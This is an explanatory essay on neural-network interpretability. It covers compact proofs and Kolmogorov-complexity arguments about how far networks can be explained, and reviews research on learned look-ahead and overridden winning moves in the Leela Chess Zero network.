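The networks are just as accurate whichever proof we use, but the guarantee weakens because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. When the researchers simplified several parts of the network at once, each simplification introduced a small error. These errors mostly don't accumulate in the real network, but the researchers had no short explanation of why, so the proof had to allow for the case in which they all add up. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists. If they are right, a correct outline of a large network could remain useless for guarantees, because the worst-case total of the unexplained errors would be too large.

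A proof's length has to be judged together with the accuracy it guarantees, since a program can guarantee at least 0 per cent accuracy without doing any work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a joint test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. There is some evidence that the test works, since at a given proof length, networks that matched the idealised description more closely tended to receive better guarantees, though the correlation was only moderate. The researchers also concede that their proofs taught them nothing fundamentally new about the networks, which had one attention layer and no ordinary layers.

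To apply the method to chess, someone would have to define a correct move. The endgame tables do this for positions with up to seven pieces, but for most other positions nobody knows the correct move. One could instead try to prove how often a network's move agrees with the move that an explanation predicts. This would test the prediction claim directly, but the errors that were already a problem with a single layer could build up across many more layers.

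### Tic-tac-toe, Go and short descriptions

The adding network has a short description at least partly because addition has one. Lillicrap and Kording argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that we should not expect this for hard tasks. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. No one knows a short way to state how good a Go position is, despite a long tradition of instructional books. Lillicrap and Kording think that the rules of good Go have a "heavy tail", meaning that any small set of them leaves out much of what makes for better play. A network that plays Go well reflects this complexity, so it may not have a short description either.

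They conclude that we understand these networks best through the code that trains them, and that neuroscientists might likewise learn more from how brains develop and learn than from their finished wiring. The training code fits on a few pages and people understand it, but nobody can say how the trained network chooses one move over another. They add that researchers could not readily compress image-recognition networks below about 100,000 numbers, and even the compressed versions were not readable.

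The argument doesn't rule out a short description that nobody has found yet. Before anyone had analysed the adding network, someone could have looked at its 200,000 weights and made the same argument about it. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge this gap. They allow that people may eventually understand such networks, and they suggest that researchers who think this is impossible look for a proof.

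A huge number of possible games doesn't rule out a simple method of play either. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from piles, and the game can have as many positions as we like, yet a one-line calculation on the pile sizes gives perfect play. Go may be nothing like Nim, but its number of possible games doesn't show that. The heavy tail is better evidence, though it relies on the experience of people who tried to write the rules down, and they may have lacked the right concepts.

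Lillicrap and Kording also argue that a trained network is hard to compress because its knowledge comes from a complicated world. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no short principle yields these facts. But this argument applies much better to a network trained on photographs than to AlphaZero, whose only input from the world was the rules of chess. Everything else in its weights came from the training program and some random numbers, which a computer can generate from a short seed. If DeepMind had made the training exactly repeatable, a fairly short program could reproduce the network.

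In this sense, a very strong chess network can have a short description. The description would be useless for predicting the next move, because one would first have to repeat all of the training. The program that fills an endgame table is likewise short but slow to run. To fall within the human window, a description must need little calculation as well as little memory. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is stronger if we read it as being about descriptions that are both short and quick to apply. It is still a conjecture, but the self-play example no longer counts against it.

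A description might also leave things out and still be useful. Physicists can't list the state of every atom in a gas, but they can predict much of its behavior from its temperature and pressure. Some neuroscientists hope for a similar middle level of description for the brain. Lillicrap and Kording reject the analogy because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry effects from as far back as birth. They also doubt that a compact model could perform a task in an environment that itself has no compact description.

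The adding network suggests that a network's units don't have to be identical for a good middle-level description to be possible. Its units all have different weights, but most of them fall into five groups by frequency, which is enough. Researchers would have to look inside a chess network to find out whether its units form similar groups. A description that reliably forecast when a chess network would give up material for an attack would be valuable even if it played chess badly. Lillicrap and Kording similarly think a rough model could improve predictions of eye movements, so their objection is strongest against a compact model that would replace the network.

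### What the Complexity Gap theorem rules out

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, appears to supply the missing proof. He treats a network as a function f that turns each input into an output. An explanation is another function g that takes the same inputs, gives approximately the same outputs and is simple enough for people to interpret. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f.

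Under the Complexity Gap theorem, f(x) and g(x) differ for at least one input x if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the choice of programming language.

For the proof, suppose g is simpler than f by this margin but gives the same output for every input. Then f and g are the same function, so the shortest program for g also computes f. K(f) therefore can't be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

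This is correct but weak, because the two functions may differ on only one input. An explanation of a chess network could predict its move in every position but one and still satisfy the theorem. Rao also derives a minimum size for the worst error, but for a program that picks moves, that minimum amounts to only one wrong move in some position. He argues, too, that an explanation for a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than one for all of them. His proofs therefore don't rule out a short, accurate account of how a network plays rook endings.

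The theorem also depends on what we count as the output. Suppose the adding network answers all 12,769 sums correctly. If we count only its answer as the output, f is addition modulo 113, and "add the numbers and take the remainder" is a perfect explanation by Rao's definition, even though it leaves out the circles, the frequencies and everything else inside the network. If we count the full list of scores, the same phrase explains almost nothing, and the ten-number formula is a good but imperfect explanation.

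K(f) is different from the number of weights in the network and may be far smaller than that number suggests. No general method can compute it. If a chess network's self-play training is repeatable, K(f) is at most about the length of the training program, including the rules and the random seed. The theorem applies only to explanations even shorter than that, so it does not limit book-length explanations. Rao suggests that Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to the least mental effort needed to understand a function. The training program is a counterexample because its length does not reflect how long it takes to run.

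Finally, Rao's definition covers only explanations that could stand in for the network. Someone who asks why Leela gave up its queen may want to know what caused that one decision, and a true answer need not predict any other move. (Whether simplicity makes an explanation better is a separate matter.)

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, cites the theorem and defends a stronger thesis. He argues that a complete set of readable rules for a large language model would amount to an expert system, a program built from if-then rules supplied by specialists. Because expert systems have proved weaker than language models, he concludes that no such set of rules can exist and that the valuable abilities must lie in what rules cannot capture. He extends the argument to any system that acquires complex skills through many continuous, interacting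 quantities.

But expert systems contained only the rules that people managed to write by interviewing specialists. Their weakness doesn't show that a readable description extracted from a trained network must be equally weak. The adding network also works with continuous quantities that act together, yet a line of trigonometry describes its scores well. The network uses the frequencies in that line to add, and it performed slightly better when researchers removed nearly everything else. Cheng could fairly reply that addition is too simple to count as a complex skill. The evidence would then have to come from a network that does something hard.

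## How Leela Chess Zero represents future moves

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Leela's network looks ahead, meaning that it uses information about future moves to choose its present one. The study found internal signals tied to the squares of later moves, and changing those signals changed the network's choice. Leela's network is the closest real counterpart to the one in the thought experiment.

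The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It represents each square as a list of 768 activations and processes the squares much as a language model processes tokens (words or parts of words). Jenner and colleagues ran it without search. An account on the chess site Lichess that plays from a slightly smaller Leela network, also without search, has reached a rating above 2600, which is clearly below the best human players and far above most amateurs.

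Squares exchange information through attention. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and for every board each head computes a table of 64 × 64 numbers that set how much information each square receives from every other square. The network scores a move using only two of its 64 lists, those for the squares where the piece starts and lands. A checkmate elsewhere on the board can therefore influence a knight move only if information about it reaches one of the knight's two squares before the last layer.

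### Choosing the puzzles

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, giving check to the king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the h-file. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as one move, so the knight's move is the first, the capture the second and the rook's move the third. The rest of this section uses the same convention.

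The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a known principal variation of at least three moves. A network could solve many of these without look-ahead. For example, it could learn to recognise and favour knight moves that attack two pieces at once, because these are often good. To remove the easy puzzles, the researchers used a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of 10 per cent or less and the large network gave each of them at least 50 per cent. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that there was one definite third move to look for.

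About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent, remained. In the accompanying forum post, also called *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner recalls that results on unfiltered puzzles were noisy and the effects often small. The results became much cleaner once the weak network had screened out the easy positions.

The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, from 47 per cent to 83 per cent. The reply usually lands there because it captures a sacrificed piece, as on g6. Most of the effects below are weaker in puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere.

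The researchers kept only puzzles that the large network solves so that they would know which line to look for in its activations. When the network plays a wrong move, it may be representing any of many wrong lines, and nobody knows which.

Jenner and colleagues also used the weak network to choose the altered boards that patching takes activations from. When they patched from an unrelated puzzle, which changes too much, many parts of the network seemed to matter. So for each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred small changes, such as adding or removing a pawn or moving a piece. It kept those that cut the large network's probability for the right move to below 10 per cent but hardly lowered the weak network's. It also dropped any that gave the solver something even better, such as a free queen, and from the rest picked the change that least disturbed the weak network's move probabilities.

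In the knight puzzle, the altered board differs on h6. That square lies between h4 and h8, so a piece there blocks the rook's check and spoils the sacrifice. The weak network, which did not find the sacrifice, barely responds to the difference.

### Patching the rook's square

The researchers then ran the network on the original board and replaced the list for one square in one layer with the list from the altered board. In the knight puzzle, replacing the list for h6, the only square on which the two boards differ, has the largest effect in an early layer. In late layers, replacing the list for g6 has the largest effect, because the network computes the score of the knight's move partly from that list. Both results are unsurprising given the network's design.

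In the middle layers, however, the most important square is h4. Its contents are the same on the original and altered boards, and the rook can't reach it until the third move. Yet by these layers the network's list for h4 depends on what is on h6, and replacing that list with the one from the altered board lowers the probability the network gives the knight's move.

The pattern holds across the whole set. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowers the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among all squares except the altered one and the landing squares of the first and third moves. Those maxima average 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. This is a strict comparison because it sets one square chosen in advance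 against the best of 61 chosen afterwards. The result makes it unlikely that the landing squares matter only because they tend to be in busy parts of the board.

The effect on individual puzzles varies considerably around the average. In an interview with Filan (2024), *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that some puzzles show essentially no effect even after all the filtering. Where there is an effect, a probability of 50 or 60 per cent often drops to about 10. He thought he could explain many of the individual exceptions but conceded that this shouldn't necessarily convince others.

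Patching the square of the second move, the opponent's reply, has no comparable effect, even in positions where the first two moves are to different squares. The researchers don't know why. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter in this set of positions, or that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse.

### From h4 back to g6

Information stored on h4 can't affect the score of the knight's move until it reaches one of that move's squares. To find the route, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time. The twelfth head in the twelfth layer, L12H12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 entries in this head's table was the one that lets the first move's landing square take information from the third move's landing square. In the knight puzzle, this entry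 carries information from h4 to g6. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", although everything happens within one pass over a single board.

To test this, they set that one entry to zero and left the rest of the network alone. In more than 10 per cent of the puzzles, the log-odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. The network computes about 1.5 million such entries for every board (360 heads with 4,096 each), so it is remarkable that a single one has such a large effect. Across the whole set of puzzles, zeroing this entry has a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together.

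Still, removing the entry had an effect smaller than 1.5 in most puzzles. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, the result reverses, and zeroing the other 4,095 entries does more damage than removing this one. L12H12 is therefore one of several routes, and it probably has other functions in such positions.

### Heads that follow the pieces

Other heads correspond to the spatial relations in the thought experiment. The researchers looked through attention tables for random positions and found 22 heads in which squares mostly exchange information with squares a knight's move away. Another 27 follow the bishop's diagonals, and 29 follow the rook's ranks and files. These piece-movement heads make up more than a fifth of the 360 heads and are spread fairly evenly over the layers. There seem to be very few queen heads, perhaps because rook and bishop heads together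 cover the queen's moves.

The network's input supplies some of this geometry. Along with the pieces, the network receives a fixed code for each square, marking every square that some type of piece could reach from there in one move. The code doesn't distinguish between types of piece, and training produced the separate heads for knights, bishops and rooks.

A head that follows rook moves could just record what the rooks attack now. To test whether such heads help the network look ahead, Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving the square where the third move lands, but only in heads for the piece that makes that move. In the knight puzzle, they would block what the rook heads carry away from h4 while leaving the link between h4 and d4, so that the network could still represent the rook's move but not its consequences. The experiment itself used puzzles whose lines continue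 beyond the third move, so that there were further consequences to work out.

In 60 per cent of these puzzles, the log-odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same links in heads for other pieces, or cutting links from a random square, made little difference. These results are stronger evidence for the thought experiment's mechanism than the tables alone, because they tie a specific kind of piece on a specific future square to the choice of current move.

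The label "rook head" describes which squares a head connects, but not what the numbers passed between them represent, which might be an attack, a blocked line or something with no name in chess. Jenner and colleagues add that the same heads probably have many simpler uses, and that other heads, not tied to one type of piece, probably contribute to look-ahead too. So much of the claim about meaning still holds, even for this well-labelled part of the network.

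### A probe for the third move

Patching h4 shows that something stored there matters. To find out whether the activations also identify the third move, the researchers trained a probe. They modelled it on the calculation by which an attention head decides how much one square should take from another. Given the first move's landing square, here g6, the probe scores every square y on the board as a possible landing square for the third move:

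score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(g6))

Here h(y) is the network's list of 768 numbers for square y after a given layer. U and V are two learned tables of numbers that each reduce such a list to 32 numbers. The dot means multiplying the two shorter lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The full formula also adds a learned constant. A standard function then turns the 64 scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form predicts the moving piece's starting square.

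The researchers trained the probe on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. When applied after layer 12, it identified the right landing square 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15 per cent of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles itself.

The 92 per cent accuracy applies to puzzles with a nearly forced line that the network solves. In an ordinary position, the third move may depend on which of several replies the opponent chooses, so no probe could predict it as reliably. The probe also needs the network's chosen first move as an input, so it cannot help anyone predict that choice.

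The probe also does not provide a way to control the network. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often makes the network play badly, but that random changes do similar damage. His group had no result showing that adding such a direction could make the network play a different move of their choice. The evidence that future moves influence the decision therefore comes from the experiments with squares and heads.

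### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. Cruz sorted puzzles by the squares on which successive moves land. The knight puzzle is labeled 112 because its first two moves land on one square and its third on another. A puzzle whose three moves land on different squares is labeled 123.

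The sorting showed how specialised the attention heads are. Patching the output of L12H12 lowers the log-odds of the right move by 0.73 on average in the 112 group, the largest effect of any head in the three-move puzzles. L12H12 matters less in the other groups, and no single head has a strong effect in the 122 and 123 groups. L12H12 is also more important when the line ends in checkmate, as it does after the knight sacrifice. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, seems to play a similar role in longer lines that do not end in mate.

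The landing square of the fifth move matters too, but how much depends on the pattern. The effect is strong in 11223 puzzles, where the solver gives up a piece on one square, gives up another on a second square and then moves to a third. It is moderate in 11234 puzzles and barely visible in 11233 puzzles, where the solver's last move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. Cruz found the same order among three-move puzzles, with the strongest effect in 112, then 123, then 122. He infers that the network applies similar mechanisms to moves one to three and to moves three to five, instead of having learned each stage separately. His ablations of L12H12 mostly fit this account, though the results for the 12334 and 12344 groups do not.

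The signal for the seventh move is faint. Cruz collected about 2,200 puzzles of this length, with looser filters because long puzzles are scarce. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz counts both players' moves, so the seventh move is only the solver's fourth, but this is still well beyond what Jenner and colleagues had tested.

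### Two lines at once

All the experiments so far follow a single line of play, whereas the search programs in chess engines compare many. In his forum post, Jenner uses this difference to distinguish look-ahead from search. A network would be looking ahead, but arguably not searching, if it examined one promising line and, when that failed, fell back on a safe-looking move without examining where that move led.

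Cruz looked for positions in which the network gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent and each move has its own clear continuation. Of more than four million Lichess puzzles, 609 met his conditions. When he patched the square of the third move in one line, the odds of the other line's first move often rose. He takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines.

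The result suggests that the network holds information about both lines, but it is weaker evidence that the network compares them. Move probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so anything that lowers B's probability automatically raises those of the other moves, including A. Two independent calculations, one for each line, would produce the same pattern. The groups were also small (those Cruz plotted had 36 to 111 puzzles each), and in half or more of the puzzles the network was less evenly divided than he had intended.

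A test that measures the network's estimate of who will win avoids this problem, because two good moves do not have to share that estimate. Jenner described such a test to Filan, using puzzles with two ways to start a mating attack. Interfering with one left the estimate high, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the sum of the two separate effects, as if the network needed only one attack to work. This looks more like a comparison of lines, but his group tried it on only a handful of positions and never published it. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) break Leela's computation into sparse features in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* and also report what they call parallel reasoning.

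### Look-ahead or a very good memory for patterns

A commenter on Jenner's post used the knight puzzle to illustrate a different explanation. During training, the network might learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, its escape to g8 is covered and a rook can reach the h-file. At first it would recommend the sacrifice in some positions where the sacrifice fails. It would gradually learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 or a black knight on g2 guards h4. The network would end up with a detailed multi-move pattern that includes h4. Interfering with h4 would then lower the probability of the knight's move, as Jenner and colleagues found, even though the network never works through the moves.

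The commenter would tell a general procedure from a stored pattern by testing the network on combinations absent from its training games. A network using a general procedure would consider the rook's move to h4, find the bishop's block and reject the sacrifice, even if no training game had contained that block, while one relying on a stored pattern would miss the block.

Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between memorising patterns and learning a procedure. A network might learn the bishop's block for a mate on h4 only, for any mate on the h-file, for any mate by a rook, or for any attack along a line. Each pattern is more general than the last, and the most general ones are hard to distinguish from a procedure. He places Leela somewhere in the middle. He thinks the best evidence that it isn't at the memorising end is that the same attention heads play the same role in a broad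 range of positions.

Patching can show that the choice depends on information about h4, but not whether the network obtained that information by a general procedure or from a large stock of special cases. The commenter is therefore right that these methods do not settle the matter. But a pattern that includes "the rook can reach h4 and nothing can interfere there" does use information about a future move, which is all that Jenner and colleagues claim when they speak of look-ahead. The commenter's account does not contradict that claim. Cruz likewise says that he cannot tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

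The critic later tried the network on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with only one winning move. It chose the right first move in slightly more than half. But in the problems that end in mate, its estimate of White's chance of winning was only about 40 per cent when it chose correctly, against about 30 per cent when it did not. A player who had found the mate would be nearly certain of winning. The estimate was also no lower for longer mates, which are harder to calculate. The critic thinks the network usually recognises a promising move without having worked out that it wins.

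Jenner thought these problems were so hard that many of the correct answers were lucky, meaning that the right move happened to look natural. The weak network was meant to screen such cases out of his own puzzles. In the final version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions on those puzzles, measuring Leela's estimate of winning instead of its move. The results were similar, so the estimate does depend on future squares there. The two sets of findings are compatible if the network looks ahead in some sharp tactical positions and relies on resemblance in many others.

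That would also fit the paper's caveats. Jenner and his co-authors say they have no precise description of the algorithm, followed only one line of play and chose unusually complex positions. Jenner adds in his post that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. He suspects that some look-ahead is always happening but often makes no difference because simpler signals already favour the same move.

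### What these results let us predict

These papers let a reader make useful forecasts about interventions on new puzzles. In a puzzle that passes the same filters, with a sacrifice, a capture and a mate on another square, replacing the list for the mating square in layer 10 will probably lower the right move's odds more than replacing the list for an unrelated square. If the line continues after the third move, cutting the links out of that move's square will probably do more harm in heads for the piece that moves there than in heads for other pieces. These forecasts hold on average. In any one puzzle the effect may be large or absent, and the papers give only rough guidance, such as Cruz's patterns, for predicting which.

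The forecasts also relied on knowing the solution in advance. Jenner and colleagues knew which square to patch because Lichess supplies the principal variation with each puzzle, and they knew what the network would play because they had discarded every puzzle in which it played something else. Neither they nor Cruz tested whether knowledge of the heads helps predict the network's move in a position before running the network on it.

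Knowing this mechanism probably doesn't help much at present in predicting the network's moves. If a black bishop is added on d2 in the knight puzzle, a competent player sees that it can block on h6, concludes that the sacrifice fails and expects a strong network to avoid it. This prediction comes from knowing chess. The known mechanism adds that information about h4 may reach g6 through L12H12, but not whether the network has detected the bishop's block or how much weight it gives the block against everything that favours the knight's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the same network can even have the solution available and play something else.

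## When Leela finds the right move and plays another

Look-ahead does not always determine what the network plays. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) extracted the top-ranked move from every layer of the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. In some puzzles, the winning move ranked first partway through the network but no longer did by the end. The researchers have since extended the study, now titled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, to find out what goes wrong in these puzzles.

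### Reading a move off every layer

Leela's network has 15 layers, followed by a policy head that normally turns the last layer's activations into move probabilities. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020, instead feeds the policy head activations from an intermediate layer. This shows which move the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing.

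In most language models this is easy, because each layer adds its output to a running list of activations and otherwise leaves the list alone. Leela's network also rescales the list after every addition, so that its numbers keep a standard spread. It does this twice in each layer, once after attention and once after the ordinary units. If h is the list for one square, each step is:

new h = rescale(2.34 × h + output)

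Training fitted the policy head to lists that had gone through all 30 rescalings, so it may misread a list taken from the middle. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set every later output to zero but kept the later rescalings:

new h = rescale(2.34 × h)

They also dropped the learned constants that the later layers add. Keeping those constants changed the share of puzzles solved at any layer by at most 2.7 percentage points. A common alternative is to train a separate decoder for each layer to reproduce the network's final output, but that training penalises the disagreements with that output that the researchers wanted to study.

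To see how good the readings were, the researchers held a tournament in which the reading from each layer played as a separate engine. Each engine played 6,400 games. The layers are numbered from 0, so the last is layer 14.

| Reading taken after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
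| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly in the early layers, slowly through the middle layers and steeply towards the end. The last layer alone adds about 600 points, an advantage that should give a player a score of about 97 per cent.

The preferred move in a single position changes in a much less orderly way. In one puzzle that the network solves with a knight sacrifice, the sacrifice first leads at layer 6. A queen check leads at layers 9 and 10, the sacrifice at layer 11, and a quiet rook move at layer 12, before the sacrifice finishes with 88 per cent probability. A reading from the middle of the network is therefore best treated as the policy head's output on an unfinished computation, not necessarily as a decision that the network reached and later reversed.

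### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the winning first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They filtered the Lichess puzzles much as in the original look-ahead experiments, but required the full network to give a probability above 50 per cent only to each of the solver's later moves, once the earlier moves had been played. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves. They also found forgotten puzzles for every other Leela network they tried.

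The winning first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In 68.3 per cent of them, the network plays a quiet move instead.

In one of these puzzles, Black is losing badly but has a mate in two, which begins when the queen captures on f1 with check. Before the first layer, the reading gives this capture less than 1 per cent. After the first layer, the capture has 46 per cent and the lead, which it keeps up to layer 13. It peaks at 88 per cent at layer 12, drops to 31 per cent at layer 13 and ends with 6 per cent. The network instead retreats the queen to c8, which has 37 per cent and leaves Black almost five pawns behind, according to Stockfish.

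The network's value estimate seems to make this worse, because it gives Black a 99.8 per cent chance of winning after the queen's capture and 0.3 per cent after the retreat. In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the value estimate is higher after the winning move than after the move the network plays.

But these estimates are for positions after the winning move has been played, when the win is much easier to see. Before Black moves in the mate-in-two position, the network gives Black only a 1.4 per cent chance. For the forgotten puzzles, the average estimate rises from 21.6 per cent before the winning move to 75.6 per cent after it. For solved puzzles, it is already 63.0 per cent before the move. So the two outputs do not contradict each other about the same position.

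The researchers checked this with a standard relation between the value of a position and the values of the positions that can follow it:

value now = sum over legal moves of p(move) × value after the move

In forgotten puzzles, the network gives the winning move an average probability of 16.9 per cent and, after it is played, a 75.7 per cent chance of winning. Multiplying the two gives 12.8 percentage points. All the other moves together add about 10 more, and the total of 23.0 per cent is close to the network's direct value estimate of 21.6. That estimate is low because it reflects the moves the network is likely to play.

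### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the main experiments of Jenner and colleagues to test whether the network fails on these puzzles because it does not look ahead. Patching the square where the third move lands again lowered the winning move's odds much more than patching most other squares. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if this effect was larger than 95 per cent of the effects at randomly chosen squares, and found it in 85.9 per cent of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles that suited the test.

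A probe could still predict the third move from the activations on the forgotten puzzles, with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on the solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of that gap may be unrelated to look-ahead.

The third experiment again cut the single L12H12 entry that links the third move's square to the first move's. In the mate in two, this lowered the probability of the queen's capture from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. In 61.6 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, cutting that one entry did more damage than cutting all the head's other entries together.

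These results show that information about the third move is present and still raises the odds of the winning move. They don't show that look-ahead put the move in first place in earlier layers. In the mate in two, the queen's capture already leads after the first layer, probably because captures and checks are often worth playing. Its later rise from 60 to 88 per cent happens at layer 12, which contains L12H12, and looks more like a result of look-ahead.

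A further test used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move still led at layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 entry removed the winning move from first place in 29.9 per cent of them, while cutting all the head's other entries did so in 9.8 per cent. Also cutting the matching entry in L13H3, one of the heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead, raised the figure to 44.4 per cent, against 7.5 per cent for a comparable cut elsewhere in the two heads.

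These figures are minimums, because information can reach the first move's square by other routes. But the direct evidence that the lead depended on look-ahead covers less than half of this subset. In the rest, the same information may travel by those other routes, or the network may favour the winning move for a simpler reason. The researchers' statement that the network computes the right solution and does not use it is well supported for many of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, but not for all of them.

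### A preference for safe play

The researchers locate the override in the last layer, where the ordinary units seem to cause most of it. In the forgotten puzzles, the median probability of the winning move falls from 26 per cent at layer 13 to 16 per cent at the end. In the solved puzzles, the same layer raises it from 47 to 80 per cent, so removing the layer would do far more harm than good.

The last layer doesn't explain every case, however. The winning move still leads at layer 13 in only about 44 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in the rest another move has already overtaken it.

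To describe what the late layers favour, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed terms from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, such as king safety and threats. For each legal move, they calculated how much it would change a term. They then averaged these changes, weighting each by the probability that a given layer gives the move:

preference = sum over legal moves of p(move) × change in the term

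Suppose a layer gives 70 per cent to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30 per cent to a move that worsens it by 10. Its preference for king safety is 14 − 3, or 11 points. The researchers calculated these preferences for 10,000 positions from games between engines. The early and middle layers leaned towards attack, with high scores for making threats and exposing the enemy king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

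This shift might be unrelated to the forgotten puzzles, so the researchers tried steering. For each term and layer, they calculated which small change in the activations would most increase the final output's preference for that term. They averaged these changes over the same kind of ordinary positions to get one direction of 768 numbers, which they could add to or subtract from the activations for all 64 squares.

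The best result came from reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but got 129 wrong that it had solved before. With the same setting, it solved 71.7 per cent of the large collection of forgotten puzzles, excluding the 53 that also appeared in the general set.

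### How far the steering results go

A researcher who tries many terms, layers and strengths will find some setting that helps by luck. To guard against this, Sandmann and colleagues chose the setting on a random half of the general puzzles, measured it on the other half, and repeated the process 200 times. The chosen term was related to safety every time, and in 180 of the 200 trials it was the opponent's threats at layer 13. Fifty random directions tested the same way helped much less. The forgotten puzzles played no part in choosing the setting, so the 71.7 per cent is a fair result in that respect.

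Another worry is that "less safety" might just mean "more captures and checks". Puzzles reward such moves, so any push towards them would raise the score, whatever had caused the original mistakes. The researchers measured how well each of 31 Stockfish terms distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other candidates. Terms that distinguished them better also tended to work better for steering, with correlations of about 0.4. But three of the four safety terms worked clearly better than this relationship predicted, and the fourth, the safety of the network's own king, only slightly better.

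With steering, the network solved 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, and 34.4 per cent of those in which the winning move had never led at any layer. (Together with the 519 new solutions, these percentages imply that about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten, or roughly two in five of the network's failures.) The 34.4 per cent figure suggests that steering also makes the network more likely to play sharp moves in general, because lifting an override should do little for puzzles the network had never solved at any layer.

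A result from the early layers supports the researchers' account better. Steering the network towards attack at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. The winning move's probability hardly changed through the middle of the network, so the steering doesn't seem to have strengthened the solution there. About three quarters of the gain in the move's log-odds came in the last layer, as expected if steering weakens an override in that layer.

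Steering the network in this direction is enough to change many of its answers. This doesn't show that the direction represents safety inside the network, or that it caused the original answers. The researchers use the Stockfish terms as proxies for safety, and these terms describe a position only one move ahead. The researchers also haven't worked out how the network's weights produce the preference. They conclude that a preference for safe play is a main cause of forgotten puzzles. This is the best available explanation, but it describes a tendency and is much less detailed than the account of L12H12.

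### Training and search

Leela's policy network is trained to match the results of a search, but it probably did not learn to reject these sacrifices from that search. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search with its training settings on every forgotten puzzle. On average, it gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the winning move, and it visited that move most often in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles.

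So training would have pushed the network toward the winning move if these positions had come up, but they most likely never did. The researchers suggest that the network learned a preference that helps in ordinary games and applied it to positions where it leads to worse moves. This would also explain how the last layer can add 600 rating points and still replace the right move with a wrong one in thousands of puzzles.

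The full engine usually corrects the mistake. At each step, its search follows the move with the highest total of two terms, the average value found so far and a bonus for moves it has seldom tried:

bonus = c × p × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here p is the policy network's probability for the move, and c is a number that grows slowly during the search. The queen's capture has a probability of 31 per cent at layer 13 and 6 per cent after the last layer. If the search has made 100 visits to other moves and has not yet tried the capture, the first probability gives it a bonus of 3.1c and the second a bonus of 0.6c. The search therefore tries the capture later because of the last layer. Once it does, the value estimate for the new position is usually high enough for the search to keep exploring the move.

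The delay shows up when the engine may evaluate only a few positions. The researchers compared the normal engine with one that took its move probabilities from layer 13:

| Positions evaluated | Forgotten puzzles solved, normal engine | Forgotten puzzles solved, layer 13 probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
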